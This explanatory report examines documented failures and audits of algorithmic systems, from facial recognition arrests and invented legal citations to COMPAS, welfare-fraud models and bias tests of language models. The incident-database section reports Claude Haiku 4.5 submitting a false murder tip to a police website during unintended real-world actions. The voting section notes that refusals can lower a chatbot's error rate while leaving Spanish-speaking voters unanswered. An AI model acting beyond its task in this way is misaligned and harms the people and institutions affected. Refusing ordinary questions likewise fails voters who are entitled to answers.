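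Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the complaint in her $10 million lawsuit. The thief had shown a fake ID, which an investigator in West Fargo used for a facial recognition search. The search suggested Lipps based on a social media photo.

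If the fake ID carried Lipps's own photo, the software may have matched it correctly, but the match would not show who had presented the card. According to the complaint, Lipps differed from the woman on the banks' surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos, and had never been to North Dakota. The Fargo detective who requested the warrant is not accused of using the software himself, so here too the match passed from one investigator to another.

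Prosecutors dropped the charges after bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. The match does not account for all of her time in jail, because Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software.

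### The rule that a match is only a lead

Police guidance generally treats a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence. T. K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, told reporters after Dillon's arrest that he would probably throw out an officer who presented a match as probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest.

The police department in Florence, Kentucky, has such a policy too, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet decided whether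 the detective relied on the face recognition match alone.

Officers can also follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose by confirming a facial recognition match with a line-up built around that match. A settlement in Detroit, where police had wrongly arrested three people, now bars officers from requesting a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

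Yu and Wessler counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by spring 2026. Osorio's is not on their list, so the total is at least 15. These cases show that officers sometimes ignore the guidance, but not how often. A Washington Post investigation listed by the AI Incident Database found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition matches, which they seldom disclosed. Dividing 15 by those hundreds would not give an error rate, because people who never learn about a match cannot report that it was wrong.

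### Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups?

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, although Williams and Dillon are white. Tests of the software offer one explanation. Testers take pairs of photos of different people and measure how often the software accepts a pair as the same person. They can calculate this false match rate separately for each group.

According to Yu and Wessler, several studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most algorithms tested by the US standards institute NIST have shown bias, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups.

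Differences in false match rates between groups matter more in a search than in a single comparison. If the rate is one in 100,000 for one group and three in 100,000 for another, a search of a million photos from each group would turn up about 10 innocent people from the first and 30 from the second.

The arrests alone cannot show how much of the disparity comes from the software. Police may also run more searches in cities with many Black residents, or use databases of arrest photos in which Black people are overrepresented. Good results for the best algorithms also reveal little about a particular arrest. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police did not even know who had run the search. Even if error rates were equal, detectives could still arrest an innocent person without checking their alibi.

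### Invented legal citations

Here the wrong output is a legal source that does not exist. A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Legal citations have a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many legal documents can easily produce a new string in this form, perhaps with an airline as the defendant if the brief concerns an injury on a flight. Each part of the citation is plausible, but nothing in this process checks that the case exists.

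*Mata v. Avianca* made AI-fabricated case citations widely known in 2023. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *AI Hallucination Cases*, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, lists ten fabricated cases in that dispute.

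Many legal research tools now search a collection of real documents first and give the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that still found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The model can misinterpret a judgment it was given, which is harder to catch than a fake case because a lawyer has to read the judgment to notice the error.

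*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer. Of the 50 latest entries in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Matthew Lee's separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

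Fake citations do the most damage when they get into a decision. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case where, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge had used AI output containing invented or misdescribed cases. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's ruling that relied on nonexistent sources.

Charlotin thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity suggests. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He may well be right, since courts decide an enormous number of cases, but his database can't show whether he is, because it contains only the fabrications that a judge noticed and considered worth discussing.

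### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The insurer UnitedHealth uses the tool in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

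Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care in breach of its insurance terms.

The widely reported "90% error rate" for the tool comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The appeals figure for Michigan's fraud software had the same weakness, but a later review of cases supplied the missing information.

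High reversal rates are also common among these insurers. According to Potter, a critic of the industry, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. That is a serious criticism of the insurers, but it makes a 90% reversal rate weak evidence of what the software added.

| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
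|---|---|
| nH Predict took the place of doctors in decisions to deny care | Alleged; UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions |
| About 90% of appealed denials were reversed | Alleged |
| Denials of post-hospital care more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth, the firm behind the tool, and nH Predict in 2019 | Finding of a US Senate investigation |
| UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims | Alleged; the judge allowed this claim to proceed |

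The Senate finding is the strongest evidence against the company. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's services and software together, so the timing cannot show which caused the rise.

How staff had to use the prediction may matter more than its accuracy. Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and say that staff who missed it could be disciplined. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the documents describe the practice correctly, staff could formally overrule the software but had a strong reason not to.

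The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded staff. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so a trial could end without establishing how accurate the tool's predictions were.

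A trial is at least a year away. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and it expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines, so these dates may slip (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

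### How incident databases count failures

Incident databases collect cases like these from many fields. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions and links several reports to one incident. Its entry on Lipps, number 1,416, has six reports attached and describes a "purported" facial recognition error, according to the database's *Facial recognition systems*. When a new case has the same causes, harms and system as an earlier one, editors file it as a "variant" of the first instead of listing it separately, so a failure that harms many people in the same way may count as one incident.

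The date of an entry can also mislead. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026), an entry on Kimberlee Williams, dates from April 2026, almost five years after her arrest. Of the 15 known wrongful arrests, two happened in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2023, and three each in 2024 and 2025. This trend is much flatter than you would expect from the recent run of news stories, although more cases from the last few years may still come to light.

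Some failures become public only because the company responsible reports them. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Without the disclosure, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder and not been recorded in any database. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

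A rising count can therefore reflect more use or more reporting, even while the software improves. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmful errors per 10,000 uses | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful errors | 100 | 200 |
| Share that become public | 5% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 5 | 20 |

The system has become twice as reliable, but the database shows four times as many incidents.

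Charlotin's case counts are hard to interpret. About 1,390 of his 2,334 cases date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. But the quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

That is plausible, but part of the fall may be due to delay in adding cases. In early May the database held 1,398 cases, dozens of them from late April. The November figures imply about 1,406 cases from before April alone, so Charlotin must have added older cases since May, and he will probably find more from the autumn.

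### Chatbots' answers on voting

A test avoids these problems because the testers know how many questions they asked. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers asked common questions, worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions. Page Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

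According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Counting voters' complaints would not have shown which chatbot was wrong most often, because a popular chatbot would attract more complaints even if it made fewer mistakes per answer.

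Companies challenged this rate. Katie McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

An error rate may also not count failures to answer. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A chatbot can lower its error rate by refusing more questions, which gives voters less false information but leaves more of them without an answer. The test also does not show how many people acted on a wrong answer.

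## Statistical audits of systems in use

A statistical audit, unlike an incident database, starts with everyone a system scored over some period, including the people it judged correctly. The auditor finds out what happened to them later, such as whether they fell ill or committed another crime, and compares scores and outcomes across groups. If the groups differ, the auditor looks for the cause in the system's inputs, its training labels or the cut-off score for action.

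Getting the data is often the hardest part of an audit. Researchers could audit a US health-care algorithm because a hospital shared its records. Journalists studied a criminal risk score using data obtained under Florida's open-records laws, and Amsterdam agreed to run other journalists' tests on its own confidential data. Even with access to the records, auditors can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

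To show that software amplified human bias, an auditor also needs to know how people made the same decisions without the software, and few auditors can find that out.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

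The researchers studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so these measurements are a useful addition.

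The cause was the training label. The developer had trained the tool to predict patients' medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But when Black and White patients had the same number of chronic conditions, care for the Black patients cost $1,801 less on average, so the tool's scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Possible reasons for the lower costs include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and worse treatment by them.

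The tool selected too few Black patients given how much sicker they were than White patients, but comparing selection rates would have missed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and almost 18% of those above the threshold for automatic selection, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients.

To test the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest in data not used for training.

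| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected and identified more of the illness, but fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might accept the first model's bias, although the researchers point out that these programmes work largely by preventing medical crises.

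The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to how much a new label could raise that share.

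The researchers also looked at doctors' decisions, but only when the doctors had the tool's help. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have made it 26.9%. The researchers credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. The audit is very strong evidence that the tool turned an existing inequality in spending into an inequality in extra care, but it doesn't show whether doctors would have chosen more fairly without the tool.

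The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2019 they were still preparing a version for hospitals to use, so the 84% reduction comes from a test on existing data, not from a change in patients' care.

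### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

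ProPublica treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending. It counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. These are its results for Black and White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
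| Reoffenders with a low score | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All with a medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Medium or high scorers who reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, reanalysed the data and rejected the finding of racial bias "unequivocally", according to *Response to ProPublica* on the website of Equivant, which now sells COMPAS. Northpointe argued that the scores were about equally predictive for both groups, as the last row of the table suggests. Equal predictiveness matters to judges, who would otherwise have to interpret "high risk" differently for Black and White defendants, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points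 out.

Both sides can be right. In the invented example below, 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low risk and reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| All who reoffend | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| All who do not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
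| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

In both groups, 40% of the people labelled high risk never reoffend, yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A. This is because more people in group A are high risk, so more people there who never reoffend get the label.

If a court removed this difference by moving 286 randomly chosen high-risk people in group A to the low-risk category, group A's false positive rate would fall to 14%, the same as group B's. But about 35% of group A's low-risk people would then reoffend, compared with 20% of group B's, so a low-risk label would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

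The conflict follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the score flags only people who reoffend.

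Which measure matters more depends on the decision. Someone who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because a wrong score could keep them in jail. A judge who sees only the score needs a given score to mean the same thing for everyone.

The base rates may be biased because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, policing explains part of the difference in recorded reoffending rates between Black defendants (51%) and White defendants (39%). A score could then predict arrest equally well for both groups but still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the gap between what such a score measures and what courts want to predict as a factual problem rather than a dispute about values.

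ProPublica's data also contained a mistake, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters kept some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up but dropped non-reoffenders with equally recent scores. This inflated the reoffending rates and the share of flagged people who reoffended. The mistake does not undermine the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

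ProPublica also found that, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to get a medium or high score. This result is weaker because age strongly affects the score, and the calculation used only three age bands, with 26-year-olds and 44-year-olds in the same one. If Black defendants were younger than White defendants within a band, some of the effect of age would have been counted as an effect of race.

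### Broward County before and after COMPAS

None of these figures compares COMPAS with judges. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as laypeople, and no better than a simple formula with two inputs. That is a poor result for commercial software, but it does not show whether COMPAS predicts better or worse than the judges who decide who goes to jail.

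*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, uses more than 10,000 court records to compare sentencing in Broward County before and after the county introduced COMPAS. Defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than similar defendants had been before, and those it rated high risk were much more likely to be. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and White defendants, but the gap between them widened.

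Software can reduce confinement for both Black and White defendants while widening the gap between them. If confinement fell from 40% to 34% for Black defendants and from 30% to 20% for White defendants (invented figures), the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 14. Critics could fairly say that the software amplified a racial disparity, even though a Black defendant could still be better off with it.

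This is better evidence of amplification than ProPublica's, because it has a human baseline. But it is a before-and-after comparison in one county, so other changes in policing or sentencing could have contributed. The effect may also fade. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes research on Virginia, where judges changed their sentences after getting a risk assessment tool but later relied on it less.

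US courts still use COMPAS, a decade after ProPublica's investigation.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to estimate which welfare recipients might be committing fraud, and investigated those with the highest scores. The city had never run code designed to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

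The investigative newsroom and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information laws to get the model's code and training data. *Rotterdam Risk Score* describes their finding that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes conclude in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that migrant mothers in deprived areas were especially badly affected. They argue that the city could have noticed this before launch by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. They date the model's end to 2023, after the journalists published their findings, but the scoring had already stopped in 2021.

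These findings show how scores varied with people's characteristics, but they don't compare the model with caseworkers. Caseworkers choosing whom to investigate without the model might have been just as hard on migrant mothers, or harder. Amsterdam tested its own model against its staff.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam wanted software that would help it investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. The result, Smart Check, scored new applications using 15 pieces of information, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Lighthouse Reports describes how they also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

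A high score led to an investigation rather than a rejection. But investigators could demand bank statements from applicants or visit their homes, so a wrong flag still harmed them.

The city trained the model on past investigations, so the labels were officials' judgements about which applications deserved investigation. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. Lighthouse obtained the following results for the first version.

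| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Applicants with Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, while the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS case. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

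Unlike the record of the Dutch childcare model, these figures can be used to compare the model's flags with officials' judgements. The rates imply that officials had judged about 59.7% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% of the Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, a gap of 12.7 points. The gap in this model's flags was 18.5 points, so the model amplified the difference in officials' judgements by almost 6 points. If those judgements were already too harsh on non-Dutch applicants, the model exaggerated the true difference by even more.

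The city also compared the model's wrong flags with those from its existing screening by staff. The staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate foreigners than Dutch citizens. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreigners, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. At least by the city's chosen measure, the bias against foreigners was new, even though the model had learned from officials' decisions.

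The developers tried to remove this bias by changing how much each training example counted. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications not worth investigating. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western background and submitting an application worth investigating.

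On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

### The Amsterdam pilot

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam piloted the retrained model on all incoming applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had believed the early results vindicated the city's approach, the Pulitzer Center reports.

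The model also failed at its main purpose. Investigations rose instead of falling, and they found problems at about the same rate as when staff chose the cases. Lighthouse suggests the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training examples were applications worth investigating, whereas staff had normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model predicted far more problems than there were in practice. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations but might not have fixed the new bias.

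Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The applicants may have differed from those in the training data, and the reversal may have been partly due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. Because the model had completely replaced staff screening, the city could not check how fairly its employees would have judged the same applications.

The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the system. Lighthouse's audit has limits, since Amsterdam ran the tests and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the city had little reason to invent figures that made its project look bad.

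In tests on past cases, reweighting the data did what Amsterdam's developers intended, and they would probably have considered the model fair if they had stopped there. The city learned that the model was unfair to new applicants because it ran a limited pilot and checked the results. An audit of past cases is therefore poor assurance about how a system will treat the next applicants.

### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

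Outsiders rarely get comparable data from employers. The best-known case of a biased hiring tool comes from a news report rather than an audit. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had begun building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained it on a decade of CVs, most of them from men. The model learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

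Engineers made the model neutral towards those terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

Amazon's recruiting tool is a good example of how a model can learn a social bias from past hiring. It isn't evidence that the model amplified that bias, because the public never learned how many women the tool would have recommended or how many Amazon's recruiters chose from the same applicants.

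### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may eventually give outsiders better evidence. Many employers use Workday's software to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the company in 2023 after employers using the software had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. Three more named plaintiffs have since joined him, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

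Workday denies this. It called the lawsuit "without merit" in 2023 and now says the claims are false.

The parties first disputed whether a software supplier can be responsible for hiring decisions. The judge, Rita Lin, held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of employers who had handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She has also conditionally allowed older applicants to pursue their age discrimination claims together, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) reports.

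In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). ITPro adds that she allowed a claim to proceed about proxies, such as gaps in employment history, which could disadvantage people who have been ill. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed proper procedure.

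In the latest ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her earlier decision allowing job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. She refused because an appeal at this stage would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these decisions establishes that the software discriminates. The lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes everything in the complaint is true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy. She summarized what the court did in a much-discussed March 2026 order as "not much, carry on".

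### What Workday's records could show

Mobley's rejections are weak evidence by themselves. An applicant with a 2% chance of passing each first screening would have a 13% chance of failing 100 in a row if the results were independent. With a 5% chance of passing, that drops to 0.6%. But the results may not be independent. A particular danger of automated screening is that if many employers use the same model, the same mistake can get an applicant rejected from many jobs.

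Proving the case requires records similar to those used in the health-care audit. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the three stages of a disparate impact claim, and the table lists the most useful evidence for each.

| What must be shown | By whom | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice that looks neutral has a statistically significant effect on a protected group | Applicants | Each applicant's group, score or recommendation, and result |
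| The practice is job-related and necessary for the business | Defendant | Later job performance of the people hired, by score |
| Another practice would meet the same need with less harm, and the defendant refused to use it | Applicants | Training labels and inputs, so that experts can build and test alternatives |

*Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026), a post on a recruitment training company's blog, reports that the court has ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company that uses its AI hiring tools. Flanagan infers that the court expects liability to reach beyond Workday, but the court may only want to identify applicants who could join the case.

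Besides a customer list, experts would need results for individual applicants, separated by employer and job. If older people apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone, combined figures will show an age gap even if each employer treats all ages alike. Experts would also have to separate the software's recommendations from the choices of recruiters who saw them.

Showing that Workday's tools made discrimination *worse* would also require records of how the same employers treated similar applicants before they adopted the software. The law does not require the plaintiffs to prove this. They could win by showing an unjustified gap between groups, even if human recruiters had produced a larger one.

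## Tests of language models on decisions about people

Few employers or lenders will share the records that an audit needs, but anyone can send a language model thousands of invented applications and count its choices. The experimenter controls every word of each application, so these tests can isolate the effect of a name, sex or age better than an audit can. However, they measure only how a model responds to a prompt, not what happens to real applicants.

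### How a paired test works

Social scientists have long sent employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and counted the invitations to interview. The same design works on a language model. In the simplest version, the model rates the same file twice, once under the name Emma and once under James. A consistent difference between the ratings must come from the name.

If the model has to choose between two people, the experimenter can write two different files and swap the labels between runs. File 1 belongs to Emma and file 2 to James in the first run, and the reverse in the second. If the model picks file 1 both times, it has chosen one woman and one man, so gender made no difference. If it picks Emma both times, it either responded to the label or picked her twice by chance.

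Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and chance can affect a test's results. Over 100 independent choices, a model with no preference would usually pick women 40% to 60% of the time. Over 24,000, it would usually pick them 49.4% to 50.6% of the time, so even a small preference becomes visible.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

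*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) used label swapping on 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. The models made 24 kinds of decision. In half of them the person chosen gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and in the other half the person lost something, such as a job, a home or the right to stay in the country. For each kind of decision, Rozado gave every model 50 pairs of files, each pair twice.

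| Kind of decision | How the file signalled gender | Share of choices that went to women |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Name and a gender field | 56.4% |
| Favourable | Name only | 54.1% |
| Unfavourable | Name and a gender field | 48.7% |

To choose women 56.4% of the time, the models must have picked the woman in both versions of at least one pair in eight. Men's selection rate was 0.77 of women's (43.6 ÷ 56.4), which would fall below the four-fifths threshold in US hiring guidelines, though Rozado calls the effect small. Removing the gender field raised the ratio to 0.85. The names stayed in the files, so the experiment does not show whether removing them too would have closed the remaining gap.

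The preference for women appeared in 10 of the 12 favourable decisions, all except the two medical ones, about organ transplants and emergency treatment. In the unfavourable decisions, the only clear difference between men and women was that the models more often blamed the man for a couple's conflict. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny. The models chose White candidates slightly less often in favourable decisions, and this difference disappeared when the files no longer stated ethnicity.

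A candidate's place in the prompt mattered slightly more than gender. The models chose the person listed first in 57.2% of the favourable decisions. This doesn't distort the gender result, because label swapping puts each gender first equally often. But an employer's software may not have that safeguard, and if it listed applicants alphabetically, someone named Adams would have an advantage over someone named Young. Rozado recommends repeating each comparison in random order and averaging the results.

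### Comparing models with people

Rozado's test had no human baseline. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models with the decisions of about 1,000 people, according to the university's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026). They published the results in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*.

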